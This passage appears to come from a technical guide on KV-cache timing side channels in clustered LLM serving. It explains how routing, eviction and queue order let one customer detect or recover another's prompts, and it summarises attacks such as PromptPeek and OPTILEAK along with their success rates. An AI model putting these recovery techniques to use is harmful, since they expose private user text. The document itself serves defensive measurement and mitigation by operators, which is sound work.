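The formula assumes that the router picks replicas at random. Strict rotation can be easier to exploit, because on a quiet cluster with four replicas, a stranger's four consecutive requests reach all four. Random selection is therefore the better choice for an operator who uses cache-blind routing to make a stranger's request less likely to land on the victim's replica.

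Under cache-aware routing, an attacker gains little by repeating a probe, because the first one is already likely to reach the replica that holds the victim's text. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao sent eight probes almost at once, all with the same guess. When the victim's text wasn't in the cache, the probes reached an average of 1.57 to 1.94 of two replicas, and 2.11 to 3.11 of four. Eight random choices would reach about 3.6 of four, but this router favored the replica that had received the first probe. For a 7,168-token prefix on four replicas, the first probe had an advantage of 0.40, and none of the other seven did better.

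### Cache-aware routing and round robin compared

Sun and Xiao tested the effect of routing on clusters of two and four vLLM replicas. Each replica ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on its own GPU with its own cache, behind the router of vLLM's production stack. For background traffic, they replayed a 2023 record of real conversations on Microsoft's Azure, at either a quarter or half the rate that saturates a replica. In each trial, the victim either sent a secret once or sent other text of equal length, and the attacker then tried to tell which.

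They compared round robin with the router's prefix-aware policy, which sends a request to the replica that holds its longest cached prefix (cache affinity). The attacker had one probe per secret, except in the tests with one probe for each replica:

| Routing | Replicas | Secret (tokens) | Advantage, quarter load | Advantage, half load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache affinity | 2 | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
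| Cache affinity | 2 | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Cache affinity | 4 | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Cache affinity | 4 | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Round robin, one probe | 2 | 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Round robin, one probe | 4 | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Round robin, one probe per replica | 2 | 1,024 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Round robin, one probe per replica | 2 | 4,096 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Round robin, one probe per replica | 4 | 1,024 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
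| Round robin, one probe per replica | 4 | 4,096 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The attack's advantage on a single replica was at least 0.98 at these loads, so round robin across two replicas should cut it to about 0.49. Sun and Xiao measured 0.45, close to the prediction. Cache affinity restored most of the lost advantage.

On four replicas, round robin should have left an advantage of about 0.25, but the measured values were 0.02 and 0.11. The probe had reached the victim's replica in 13% of trials, about half the expected share. Chance may explain part of the shortfall, but round robin also assigns requests in a fixed order, so the replica that receives a probe depends on how many requests arrived after the victim's. The attacker's own requests add a regular number to that count. A different traffic pattern could push the share above one in four, so an operator should measure π under round robin before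 relying on 1/N.

With one probe per replica, the attacker regained much of the advantage for long secrets and less of it for short ones. Short secrets on four replicas were also the hardest case under cache affinity. A likely reason is that the attacker had to take readings on every replica in both arrangements, and each additional reading can be wrong, especially when the signal is small.

In these tests, Sun and Xiao timed the attacker's other requests queued behind the probe, which reveal a hit more clearly on a busy replica than the probe's own response time. The difference is large for short secrets. On a single replica at the same loads, the probe's own time gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for 1,024-token secrets, but 0.79 to 0.97 for 4,096-token secrets. For short secrets, the comparison between routing policies is therefore more useful to an operator than the absolute values. The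 samples are also small, with 30 to 55 trials for each condition in the tests with cache affinity or one probe per replica, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.60, for example, could easily be noise.

The effect of cache affinity also appeared on a larger GPU model. With two replicas, the advantage was 0.90 at quarter load and 0.75 at half load for 4,096-token secrets, and 0.93 and 0.78 for 16,384-token secrets. Secrets of 1,024 tokens were much harder to detect on this GPU, with advantages of 0.14 to 0.45. Sun and Xiao did not test any commercial services, and could not know their routing rules or cache lifetimes.

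### What changes π in a working cluster

π is the product of two probabilities. The request must reach a replica that received the victim's text, and that replica must still have the text in its cache. Sun and Xiao's tests in *Isonomy* give a realistic value for a router that weighs cache matches against load. On two replicas without any protection, 2,758 of 3,161 probes for text the victim had sent reported cached tokens, which makes π about 0.87. In the same paper, a cache-aware router sent 98% of such probes to the victim's replica, compared with 73% of probes for text that the victim hadn't sent.

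**Load overrides** lower π when the holder is busy. Under the simple cost rule with a weight of 1, the router stops favoring the holder once its queue exceeds the shortest one by at least the length of the match, so an operator can estimate the effect from the load records. Suppose this gap is at least 7,000 tokens in 8% of samples and at least 500 tokens in 40%. The router then sends a 7,000-token guess to the holder 92% of the time, and a 500-token guess only 60% of the time.

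Some routers consider load before cache contents. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a production service whose load balancer picks the few least busy replicas, then chooses the one with the best expected cache match. If load is unrelated to what a replica has cached, the probability that the only replica with the matching cache makes the shortlist is the length of the shortlist divided by the number of replicas. For a shortlist of three out of eight, this is 0.375. The probability may be lower while that replica is still processing the victim's request.

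An attacker can choose when to probe, so an operator should plan for the value of π in the quietest hours, not the average over a busy week. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) also warns against treating competing traffic as a defense. In its tests, a majority vote over nine probes raised the attacker's accuracy from 70% to 90% under ordinary traffic, and from 58% to 70% on a saturated server. To collect nine such readings, the attacker needs the victim to resend the text between probes, or must wait for its own copies to expire.

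**Copies on several replicas** raise π. If c of N replicas hold the text, a cache-blind router sends a probe to one of them with probability c/N. High load often creates such copies. *A Year in LLM Serving* describes a service in which a user's requests stayed mostly on one replica at low load, but at high load the balancer spread them over many replicas and the same prefix ended up in several caches. With eight replicas and a shortlist of three, the probability that at least one holder makes the shortlist rises from 0.375 with one holder to about 0.82 with three. A load override that diverts Alice's request can therefore make Bob's probe more likely to succeed a minute later.

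The formula for repeated tries also applies when the victim repeats a request. If Alice sends her draft i times through a random router, Bob's single probe finds a copy with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^i, as long as no copy has expired. Gu and colleagues needed 25 victim requests for one embedding service. On ten replicas, that many requests would give a single probe a 93% chance of finding the text.

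Very popular prefixes, such as a product's standard system prompt, can end up on every replica. In that case π is close to 1 under any routing rule, but a hit reveals little because so many customers have sent the same text. The operator should calculate π for the whole sensitive prompt, including any private document that follows the shared opening, because every replica can hold the system prompt when only one holds the document.

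**Cluster size** matters less under cache-aware routing than the 1/N rule suggests. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao ran a workload of conversations and shared documents without protection on clusters of different sizes. The share of prompt tokens served from cache fell from about 50% on two replicas to 42% on four, 37% on eight and 32% on 32 emulated replicas. The upper bound on the advantage for a 7,168-token prefix fell from 0.249 on two replicas to 0.186 on eight. Even, cache-blind routing would have cut the advantage to a quarter over the same range.

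**Autoscaling** changes N during the day. For text with one holder, π in a round-robin cluster is 0.125 with eight replicas at noon and 0.5 with two at night. If the cluster shrinks to a single replica, π depends only on whether the text is still cached. Sun and Xiao produced this situation by repeatedly taking one of two replicas out of service, and every probe sent while it was out ran on the victim's replica. When the cluster grows, the new replica holds nothing and has no queue, so a router that gives load enough weight may send probes there instead of to a busy holder. The effect fades as the new replica fills up.

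**Eviction** lowers π when memory is short. With a replica running at three quarters of its capacity, Sun and Xiao found that the cache had already evicted the victim's text in 2% to 11% of trials when it was about half full, and in 26% to 32% when it was 94% full. In one SGLang test with memory almost full, only 3% to 17% of probes for the victim's text still found it. The attacker's own requests added to the memory pressure. With a 70-billion-parameter model at half load, they were long enough to push out the victim's text before the probe in 37% to 54% of trials. Operators can't rely on eviction for protection, because an attacker can send less traffic or wait for a quieter period. Offloading cached text to ordinary memory can keep it available for longer, which raises π for everyone.

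**Assigning customers to replicas** can lower π for strangers more than for the customers themselves. Shao and colleagues tested this idea for serverless clouds with Double-Dip, a scheduler that places a customer's functions on machines the customer already uses and otherwise picks the machine with the fewest customers. In a simulation with 100 machines and 20 attacker accounts, attackers shared a machine with the victim 20% of the time, compared with 100% under a scheduler that resembles Google's.

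Suppose each customer is assigned two of 16 replicas at random, and the router alternates between them. If one replica holds Alice's cached prompt, her follow-up reaches it half the time. Bob, a stranger with one account, has that replica in his pair one time in eight, and his probe then reaches it half the time, so his overall chance is one in 16. A cache-aware router within each pair would raise Alice's chance to nearly 100% and Bob's to about one in eight. Bob can improve his chances by opening more accounts. In the Double-Dip simulation, the attackers' success rate rose from 6% with five accounts to 31% with 50.

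### Measuring π directly

An operator who can see cached-token counts can estimate π without a model of the router. From a test account, the operator sends a long prompt of fresh random text, waits a few seconds, and sends a second request that begins with the same text. The estimate is the share of second requests whose cached-token count covers that text. With 400 such pairs and a true value of 0.87, the estimate will usually be within about 0.03.

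The test should use several prompt lengths, several delays between the two requests, and both busy and quiet hours. Each pair of requests needs new text, because the second request also leaves a copy in the cache.

Estimating π for strangers requires sending the two requests from separate accounts. If a cache salt separates those accounts, the count will be zero even when the router sends the second request to the holder. The router's log records how often that happens. This routing matters because the victim's text still determines which queue the stranger's request joins.

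### Shared KV pools

Everything so far assumes that each replica can reuse only what it has cached itself. Some clusters add a KV pool, a common store from which any replica can load keys and values that another replica computed. The probe then doesn't have to reach the replica that processed the original text, so π is close to 1 even under cache-blind routing such as round robin, as long as the pool keeps those keys and values and makes them available to every replica.

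The timing signal may be smaller, since a replica fetches the data from the pool instead of reading it from its own GPU memory. The honest user's time saving shrinks by the same amount. If the service returns cached-token counts, they would still reveal the full hit.

Sun and Xiao did not measure their attack on shared pools, so their results for two and four replicas don't show how well it would work there. They cite other research from 2026 in which a probe's own response time revealed hits in a shared KV layer whose keys left out the salt. An engine can therefore keep customers' cache entries separate in its own memory while the shared pool behind it lets one customer's request hit another's entries.

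Operators who add a pool to a round-robin cluster should repeat the measurement of π, sending the second request to a replica that has never processed the text. If that replica reports cached tokens, the pool is serving hits across replicas. Repeating the test with a different customer's salt on each request shows whether the pool keeps those customers' cached entries separate.

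## Work out what routing does to the timing signal

Once a probe reaches the holder, the attacker still has to recognize the hit. This is easy if responses include cached-token counts. Otherwise the attacker has only the time to first token, which varies from one request to the next with other customers' traffic. On some clusters, cache-aware routing makes these timings clearer because it saves computation, which shortens queues. On others, it makes them harder to interpret because the router also chooses which queue the probe joins.

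### The three parts of the delay

In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao split the delay as follows:

time to first token = gateway time + queueing + execution

Gateway time covers the network and the router. It varies, but it is usually much shorter than the rest and doesn't depend directly on whether the probe hits the cache. Queueing lasts from the request's arrival at the replica until the engine starts work on it. Execution lasts from then until the first token is ready.

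Engines work in steps. In each step, vLLM takes tokens from waiting prompts in order of arrival, up to a fixed budget, and runs them through the model together. A new request waits for the current step to end and then for the work ahead of it. A long prompt may need several steps. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao measured about 156 milliseconds for a full step of 2,048 tokens on an L40S GPU running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At that speed, a cache hit on 7,168 tokens skips three and a half steps, or roughly 0.55 seconds, and a hit on 2,048 tokens skips one step.

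A shorter hit may save the probe almost nothing on a busy replica. Requests that share a step all wait for it to end. When a hit removes 1,024 tokens from a step, the engine can fill the space with tokens from requests further back in the queue, so the step takes about as long as before. This probably explains a result from the same paper. On one replica at a quarter and half of its capacity, a 1,024-token hit changed the probe's median time by 1 to 16 milliseconds, although computing those tokens takes about 70 milliseconds on an idle replica. The probe's times had a standard deviation of 43 to 91 milliseconds.

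### When a hit and a miss join different queues

On a single machine, a cache hit shortens execution, but the probe waits in the same queue whether it hits or misses. On a cluster with cache-aware routing, a probe that matches nothing usually goes to the replica with the least work waiting, while a probe that matches the victim's text goes to the replica that has that text cached, which may have a longer queue. Sun and Xiao call a hit's effect on the probe's placement the routing channel.

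Suppose execution takes 100 milliseconds on a hit and 700 on a miss, and the least busy replica has a queue of 50 milliseconds. Ignoring gateway time, a miss takes 750 milliseconds in total. The time for a hit depends on the holder's queue:

| Holder's queue | Time for a hit | Time for a miss | Hit is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 150 ms | 750 ms | 600 ms |
| 400 ms | 500 ms | 750 ms | 250 ms |
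| 650 ms | 750 ms | 750 ms | 0 ms |
| 900 ms | 1,000 ms | 750 ms | −250 ms |

At 650 milliseconds the longer queue cancels the saving, and beyond that a hit is slower than a miss.

A cache hit can expose the victim even when it is slower than a miss. If hits were always 250 milliseconds slower than misses, an attacker could recognize them as easily as if they were 250 milliseconds faster. Hits become hard to recognize when the holder's queue varies and the attacker doesn't know its length. Suppose the four queue lengths in the table are equally likely. An attacker who calls any time below 700 milliseconds a hit catches half of the hits with no false alarms, for an advantage of 0.5. An attacker who also calls any time above 800 milliseconds a hit catches three quarters, for an advantage of 0.75. A leakage test with a single cutoff would therefore understate the leak in this example.

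The difference in queues alone can be enough. When Sun and Xiao hid the execution saving and probed just as an idle second replica rejoined the cluster, the upper bound on the advantage was 0.433.

Routing can also make the gap larger than the execution saving, because some routers don't send misses to the shortest queue. According to SGLang, its gateway sends a request without a sufficient match to the replica with the most free cache space, as long as the cluster's load is balanced. In the example, if that replica had a 300-millisecond queue and the holder had a 50-millisecond queue, a miss would take 1,000 milliseconds and a hit 150, a gap of 850 milliseconds.

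### How far the holder's queue can grow

The routing rule limits how much longer the holder's queue can be when the probe joins it. Under the simple cost rule, the limit is the weight times the matched tokens. A rough estimate of the gap, in tokens of prefill work, is:

gap = matched tokens − extra pending work at the holder

In the earlier example, replica A has 7,000 matched tokens and 5,000 tokens of extra pending work, so the gap is 2,000 tokens. That is about 150 milliseconds at the L40S speed above, compared with about 530 if the queues were equal.

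With a weight of 1, the estimated gap can shrink to zero but can't change sign, because the router switches to the other replica when the hit would stop being faster. Lowering the weight gives an attacker fewer but clearer readings of the holder. At 0.5, fewer probes reach the holder, but each one that does keeps at least half of the saving. A weight above 1 allows the estimated gap to change sign. With AMD's typical value of 20 for separate prefill machines, the holder could have up to 20 times as much extra work as the hit saves.

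These limits assume that pending tokens predict delay exactly, which they don't. In six unprotected runs, Sun and Xiao looked at hits that ran on a different replica from the one a miss would have used. Between 9% and 38% of these hits were ready later than the predicted time for the miss, so reversals happen.

llm-d now allows much larger differences by default. Mitra, Gharaibeh and colleagues, in *Sticky Until Saturated*, describe a new default that replaces llm-d's earlier blend of scores. If any replica has cached at least 80% of the prompt, the router considers only such replicas. It lifts this restriction when the best of them would take over 18 seconds longer to produce a first token than the best other replica, by the router's own estimate. That is 30 times the 600 milliseconds a hit saves in the table above. The estimate divides each replica's pending tokens by its measured prefill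 speed, and at the default speed of 15,928 tokens per second, 18 seconds corresponds to about 287,000 tokens of extra work. Differences that large arise only when the cluster is close to saturation. Operators can set a lower limit, but they should expect stronger signals from the hits that remain.

An operator can estimate the routing channel from the router's data. For each request with a long match, the router should log the number of matched tokens, the pending work at the holder, and the pending work at the replica it would have chosen without a match. The formula then estimates the gap for each request. If most gaps are close to the full saving, the cluster leaks about as clearly as a single machine. If the gaps spread widely around zero, one probe reveals less, at least at that level of load.

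### Does cache-aware routing shorten the queues?

In the benchmark by Ayoub and colleagues, cache-aware routing nearly eliminated queueing, which would help an attacker. Under llm-d's precise routing, an average of 0.1 requests were waiting in the engines' queues, compared with 27 under random routing and 29 under routing by load alone. The cache-blind clusters repeated so much prefill work that they were overloaded, and their 90th-percentile time to first token exceeded 90 seconds. In a separate test with the same model on one replica, a repeated 10,000-token prompt took 0.6 seconds instead of 4.3. An attacker could easily miss that 3.7-second saving when delays can exceed 90 seconds, but not when there is almost no queue.

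Cache-aware routing can also make the slowest requests wait longer. In *CacheRoute*, Cheng (2026) tested routers for a 70-billion-parameter model on 60 H100 GPUs at Meta, using synthetic traffic modeled on a service for many businesses. Pinning each business to one replica raised the share of prompt tokens served from cache from 64% to 87%. But at 100 requests per second, the 99th-percentile time to first token rose from 5.7 seconds under cache-blind balancing to 8.5 seconds, because requests piled up at the busiest replica. Cheng's own router also keeps most businesses' requests on one replica but spreads the busiest businesses according to their expected load. It served 93% of prompt tokens from cache and reduced the 99th-percentile time to 1.8 seconds.

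The cache hit rate is therefore a poor guide to the noise an attacker faces. *Vesta* (2026) compares its scheduler, also called Vesta, with a variant that has nearly the same hit rate, about 92%. The mean queueing delay was 0.49 seconds with the full scheduler, which takes into account how each placement delays later requests, and 0.91 seconds with the variant.

Traffic also affects how unevenly a cache-aware router spreads the load. *TokenLake* (2025) measured cache accesses at each replica behind SGLang's router and found an average standard deviation of 99% of the mean. *A Year in LLM Serving* simulated a router that always chose the replica with the longest match and found an imbalance of only 5% to 7%. Many requests in those simulations didn't continue an earlier conversation, so the router could send them wherever there was room. A service made up almost entirely of long conversations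 would have fewer such requests to even out the load.

Tests on a single replica give the clearest baseline for how queueing affects the ability to tell cache hits from misses. *CacheSolidarity* plots the distributions of hit and miss times and reports the area they share. The best possible single probe has an advantage of 1 minus this overlap, so an overlap of 0.7 means an advantage of 0.3. The overlap grew with the request rate for every model tested, until hits and misses were nearly indistinguishable. It shrank for longer prefixes and larger models, where a hit saves more time. A faster GPU increased the overlap for short prompts because it computes misses faster.

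However, more load doesn't always hide hits better. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, a single probe was right 53% of the time under heavy contention, but 58% when the server was saturated. The paper also advises against adding artificial work to create noise, since this uses capacity and slows legitimate users.

Cache-aware routing reduces the attacker's noise when the computation it saves keeps the cluster out of overload, but it can increase that noise when a few replicas holding cached prefixes attract too much traffic. To find out which applies, an operator can measure how much queueing delay varies at the replicas that receive requests with long prefix matches. The cluster's average latency can improve even while those queues become less predictable.

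### Measurements on two, four and eight replicas

Sun and Xiao measured the combined effect in *Isonomy*. Each replica ran Llama-3.1-8B on one L40S GPU with its own cache, and the router weighed pending prefill work against cached text. In each trial, a victim with a new account sent either the guessed prefix or a different one of the same length, chosen at random. The attacker used another new account to send a probe 0.2 seconds after the victim's first token, with the guessed prefix and a fresh ending. Ordinary conversations and document queries ran at the same time, and the two-replica cluster had about 12 to 39 requests in progress at a time.

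Without any protection, the 95% upper bounds on the advantage of a single probe were:

| Length of the hit | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 0.093 | 0.054 | 0.022 |
| 7,168 tokens | 0.249 | 0.216 | 0.186 |

For long hits, an attacker who guesses from one reading is right at most about 62% of the time on two replicas and 59% on eight. For short hits, the result on two replicas is only slightly above the noise bound of 0.069 for 1,600 probes per condition, and the result on eight gives no evidence of a leak.

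One likely reason for the decline on larger clusters is that hits and misses more often joined different queues. On two replicas, 34% to 37% of the reused tokens belonged to requests that ran on a different replica from the one a miss would have gone to. This share rose to 61% on four replicas and 78% on eight. Sun and Xiao did not separate this from other effects of cluster size, such as the smaller share of text that the caches could supply.

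These figures apply to fairly busy clusters. In a test of a different model (Qwen3-30B-A3B) with only two requests in progress on two L40S replicas, the advantage was 0.84 for a 7,168-token hit. A larger model doesn't necessarily leak more under load. With Qwen3-32B on two replicas of two A100 GPUs each, the upper bounds were 0.276 for long hits and 0.044 for short ones.

Queueing noise doesn't affect cached-token counts, so an operator should deal with those first. An attacker can also remove some of the noise from the timings. Much of the variation in the measured times came from slow changes in load, which affect all requests sent at about the same time. Sun and Xiao corrected for this by adjusting each probe's time by the median of other probes in the same 30-second window, excluding any that overlapped with it. This raised the upper bound for long hits to 0.446, which corresponds to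 about 72% correct guesses. An outside attacker could attempt a similar correction by timing unrelated requests, so an operator should judge the risk by the corrected figure, even when the uncorrected one looks acceptable.

### One replica compared with two

Sun and Xiao also ran the unprotected test on a single replica, with similar load per replica. The upper bound for a 7,168-token hit was 0.334 on one replica and 0.302 on two, and another pair of runs gave 0.316 and 0.268. The noise bounds for these tests were around 0.1, so neither pair reliably shows that the second replica reduced the leak.

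A router that ignored the cache and split requests evenly would have sent half of the probes to the wrong replica, which alone should have cut 0.334 to about 0.17. It would also have repeated more prefill work, and longer queues might have lowered the figure further. Sun and Xiao did not test such a router in *Isonomy*, so 0.17 is a prediction. It supports only the claim that cache-aware routing leaks more than cache-blind routing on the same cluster. The measurements give no reason to think that a cluster with cache-aware routing leaks more than a single machine.

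Operators who move from one large replica to several behind a cache-aware router shouldn't count the extra replicas as a security improvement. If a cluster currently uses round-robin routing, its operator should treat a switch to cache-aware routing as a loss of protection, even if average latency improves.

### Why repeating a probe adds little

Random noise averages out over many independent readings. Sun and Xiao measured how quickly by combining probes for different prefixes, each with its own victim. After they corrected for load, a single probe for a long hit had an advantage of between 0.41 and 0.49. Combining 32 such probes raised the advantage to at least 0.91, and in the best case to 0.97. The number of readings an attacker needs grows with the square of the ratio of the noise to the time a hit saves, so doubling the noise only quadruples that number.

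An attacker rarely gets independent readings of a single text, because the first probe leaves its own copy of the text in the cache, which Sun and Xiao call cache pollution. The nine-probe results in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* match the standard formula for independent readings, so they don't account for this pollution.

Sending the probes together doesn't avoid the problem. vLLM registers a prompt's blocks in the cache when it schedules the prompt, so if several identical probes arrive at one replica, only the first computes the text. When Sun and Xiao sent eight probes almost at once, exactly one probe at each replica reached had to compute the text in at least 99.6% of trials. Because the router favored the replica that received the first probe, a burst of eight gave on average fewer than two useful readings with two replicas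 and two or three with four replicas.

The remaining probes did show a difference between hits and misses. On two replicas, the first probe had an advantage of 0.658 and the other seven had between 0.477 and 0.654. The later probes probably showed the difference because they had to wait while the first one computed the text. If so, their times would add little to what the attacker had already learned from the first.

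To get a fresh reading, the attacker has to wait until the text has left the caches and the victim has sent it again. Sun and Xiao note that commercial providers describe retention times from about five minutes to 24 hours. With five-minute retention, 32 readings would take more than two and a half hours, and the victim would have to send the text again in every interval. A victim who uses the text constantly makes this harder, because in a cache that discards the least recently used text first, each request from the victim also keeps the attacker's copy cached. *A Year in LLM Serving* found that about 80% of a user's repeat requests to the same model arrived within ten seconds, so the text of an active conversation may stay cached until the conversation ends.

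The limit applies to each text separately, but some attackers have many texts. Someone who wants to know whether a law firm is working on a merger might have 32 documents from the deal. They can take a reading for each document and combine the results. An operator with customers like this firm should plan for the pooled advantage of 0.91 to 0.97, not the figure for a single probe.

Cache memory limits this attack on small replicas. Thirty-two documents of 7,168 tokens total about 229,000 tokens, while each L40S replica in *Isonomy* could hold 147,200. On these replicas, Sun and Xiao gave the attacker eight candidate texts of 7,168 tokens and had it probe each one once and choose the fastest. It found the victim's text in 31% of trials on one replica, and in 24% and 30% in two runs on two replicas, compared with 12.5% by chance. The success rate was 42% to 65% when the attacker probed the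 correct text first, but 9% to 18% when that text was in one of the last three positions. Even with this short list, the wrong guesses had probably pushed the victim's text out of the cache. Replicas with more memory give less of this accidental protection. Those in Cheng's test each had room for about 641,000 tokens, enough for all 32 documents and the attacker's probes.

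## Check the order in which each replica serves its queue

After the router chooses a replica, the request joins that replica's queue, and the engine may consider cached text again when it decides which request to serve next. The engine's scheduler makes this choice, so you won't find it by reviewing the routing policy. The serving order can expose a cache hit even on a cluster whose router ignores cached text.

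### How a match moves a request forward

Most engines serve waiting requests in order of arrival. The main cache-aware alternative is longest-prefix-match scheduling, which serves the waiting request with the most cached text first. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, February 2025) explains that SGLang introduced this rule to prevent cache thrashing, in which an engine keeps discarding text that waiting requests could have reused.

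Suppose four requests are waiting at the replica that processed Alice's 5,000-token draft. In order of arrival, they are:

1. a new question with nothing in the cache
2. a request whose first 1,000 tokens are a system prompt in the cache
3. Bob's probe, which contains the draft and a short question
4. the next turn of a conversation, with 3,000 tokens in the cache

The engine serves them in this order:

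| Scheduling rule | Draft not in the cache | Draft in the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prefix match | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| First come, first served | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

A cache hit moves Bob's probe from last place in the queue to first. If Bob also sent request 2, he only has to see which of his two replies starts first to tell whether the probe hit. He doesn't need to know how long a miss usually takes, and a long queue doesn't make the result harder to read, as it does with a single response time.

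The length of the match matters less for queue order than for timing. A short hit saves so little time that queueing noise can hide it, but under a strict longest-prefix rule, one extra matching token is enough to put a request ahead of another. The signal requires a queue, because an idle replica starts each request as it arrives. Requests that run in the same batch can also return together, whatever their order in the queue.

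### Attacks that read the order of replies

Wu and colleagues call their attack PromptPeek. It relies on longest-prefix-match scheduling in SGLang, which was the engine's default when they tested it. They ran a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on one A100 GPU and used the order of replies to recover other users' prompts word for word. Many applications wrap a user's input in a fixed template, so they tested three scenarios:

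| What the attacker already knows | What the attacker recovers | Average success rate | Average share of text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the prompt | The whole prompt | 95% | 81% |
| The template | The user's input | 99% | 99% |
| The user's input and the model's answer | The template | 98% | 91% |

The success rates include partial recoveries. Without prior knowledge, the attack fully recovered 899 of 1,000 simple instructions but only 56 of 180 commercial marketplace prompts, which contained emojis, typos and irregular formatting. The attack took much less effort when the attacker knew the template. For one health template, Wu and colleagues needed 60 guesses to recover a user's gender, age, weight and height.

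These results come from conditions that favored the attacker. Only one simulated user was sending prompts, and the request counts leave out the extra requests the attacker sent to make the change of order visible. In a separate test with more traffic, the attack recovered text of about the same length with up to 200 simulated users, who together sent about 0.8 requests per second. Beyond that, new requests pushed the victim's text out of memory before the attack could finish. An attacker has more time when the model stores less data per token. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the attack fully recovered all 153 test prompts in each scenario.

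Wu and colleagues used a single GPU and left open whether an attacker in a public cloud could reach the one serving the victim. Cache-aware routing largely removes that obstacle because it tends to send the probe, and any other request that shares a long enough opening with the victim's text, to that GPU.

Wu and colleagues' most specific countermeasure is to give a request priority only if its match is longer by at least a few tokens. An attacker who recovers text step by step would then have to guess several tokens at once. Song and colleagues proposed a similar minimum for SGLang's scheduler, and would also apply it to cache reuse. Neither minimum would stop Bob, who already has the whole draft and whose probe matches by 5,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues also advise providers to find out how long cached text survives, hide cache activity from clients, and limit both the number of requests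 and the settings that clients control.

*OPTILEAK* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same signal on SGLang but improves the guesses by training the attacker's model on text from the victim's field, such as medicine or finance. On financial questions, the average number of requests per recovered token fell 12.48-fold, from 241 to 19. With a limit of 1,000 requests, the share of prompts recovered rose from 2% to 90%. On medical exam questions, the requests per token fell by only about half. Training on the wrong field made the attack worse. A model trained on finance needed 54% more requests for biomedical questions than one without this training.

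The number of requests the attack needs therefore depends on how predictable the customers' prompts are. An operator who bases request limits on PromptPeek's figures may set them too high if everyone on the service works in the same profession. Wang and colleagues suggest that operators run a simulated attacker against each new cache entry and discard the entry before a real attacker could have recovered it. This protects a prompt only if the simulated attacker guesses at least as well as the real one. It wouldn't protect Alice's draft, because Bob needs only one probe.

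Both papers also discuss keeping each user's cache separate or obscuring the signal. Wang and colleagues note that separate caches would lose many hits in a specialized service, where users often send similar text. Random delays could scramble the order of replies, but only if they were long enough to make replies from different batches overlap, which would slow the service for everyone. Serving requests in arrival order removes the reordering without either drawback, but Wang and colleagues point out that the probe's own response time would still reveal a hit.

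### Arrival order passes the saving down the queue

Arrival order is already the usual default. For *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao read the code or documentation of ten engines in October 2026, counting two versions of one engine separately. They found that all ten, including vLLM, TensorRT-LLM, the llama.cpp server and SGLang, admit waiting requests in order of arrival by default. SGLang's *Model and tokenizer* documentation lists `fcfs` (first come, first served) as the default, with `lpm` (longest prefix match) and `random` as alternatives. Wu and colleagues left arrival order out of their tests because they considered it unsuited to cache sharing, but vLLM also reuses cached text when it serves requests in arrival order.

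However, a hit still affects the requests behind it. Suppose the replica in the example serves its four requests in order of arrival, one at a time, and computes 10 tokens per millisecond. Request 1 has 500 tokens to compute, request 2 has 1,000 and request 4 has 500. Bob's probe has 5,100 tokens to compute if the draft isn't in the cache, and 100 if it is. The requests finish at these times:

| Request | Draft not in the cache | Draft in the cache |
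|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| 2 | 150 ms | 150 ms |
| 3 (Bob's probe) | 660 ms | 160 ms |
| 4 | 710 ms | 210 ms |

The hit saves 500 milliseconds of computation, so request 4 finishes 500 milliseconds sooner even though it is unrelated to the draft. Any later request would also finish 500 milliseconds sooner, as long as the replica didn't run out of work first, because removing 5,000 tokens from a queue moves everything behind them forward by 5,000 tokens. If Bob sends a second request that lands behind his probe, he can detect the hit from the timing of its reply, even if the service delays the reply to the probe.

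Sun and Xiao measured how a probe's cache hit affects other requests on an idle vLLM replica with an L40S GPU. When the probe hit 1,024 cached tokens, all 16 requests queued behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. On SGLang, hits of 256 to 4,096 tokens let queued requests finish 9 to 389 milliseconds sooner. On the vLLM replica, requests that were already generating answers also received their next tokens sooner after a hit.

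Small hits can have a large effect, because a few extra tokens can push a request into the engine's next step. In one test on an idle replica, a 16-token hit made most of the requests behind the probe finish one step sooner, or about 156 milliseconds. Timing the probe itself gave an advantage of 0.07, while timing the requests behind it gave 0.987.

On a busy replica, other customers' work makes absolute times unreliable. Sun and Xiao's attack instead compares the attacker's own requests with one another. Requests that finish in the same step receive their first tokens together, so the attacker can see which of its requests shared a step. A cache hit changes this grouping. A long queue delays all of these requests, but the attacker can still see the grouping.

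With recorded Azure traffic using up to half of the replica's capacity, a single reading detected secrets of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens with an advantage of at least 0.98. This result comes from two runs with a corrected design. In an earlier run, the advantage for 256-token secrets was only 0.50 to 0.94 because some readings ended in incomplete steps. The advantage was also at least 0.98 with a second traffic record, and at least 0.948 on a mixture-of-experts model, in which different tokens use different parts of the network.

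The attacker wrongly reported a hit in 1 of 782 trials, which is rare enough to make the attack useful against a long list of guesses. Sun and Xiao estimate that a reported hit is right at least 62% of the time if only one guess in 100 is in the cache, and at least 14% of the time if only one in 1,000 is.

They also tried the attack on an application that retrieves passages from Wikipedia to answer questions. The attacker knew when the victim asked a question and had to guess which of four passages the application had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle replica and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance. The retrieved passage revealed what the question was about, even though the victim never typed it.

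The attack requires conditions that a real cluster may not meet. The attacker's other requests must reach the same replica as the probe, close enough together that other customers' requests rarely come between them. The victim's text must also still be in the cache. At three quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, and was lowest where the cache was fullest. A proxy that encrypted the connection reduced the advantage to between 0.88 and 0.98 for secrets of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, at up to half of capacity. The earlier results for two and four replicas show how routing affects the first condition.

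### What clients of commercial services could detect

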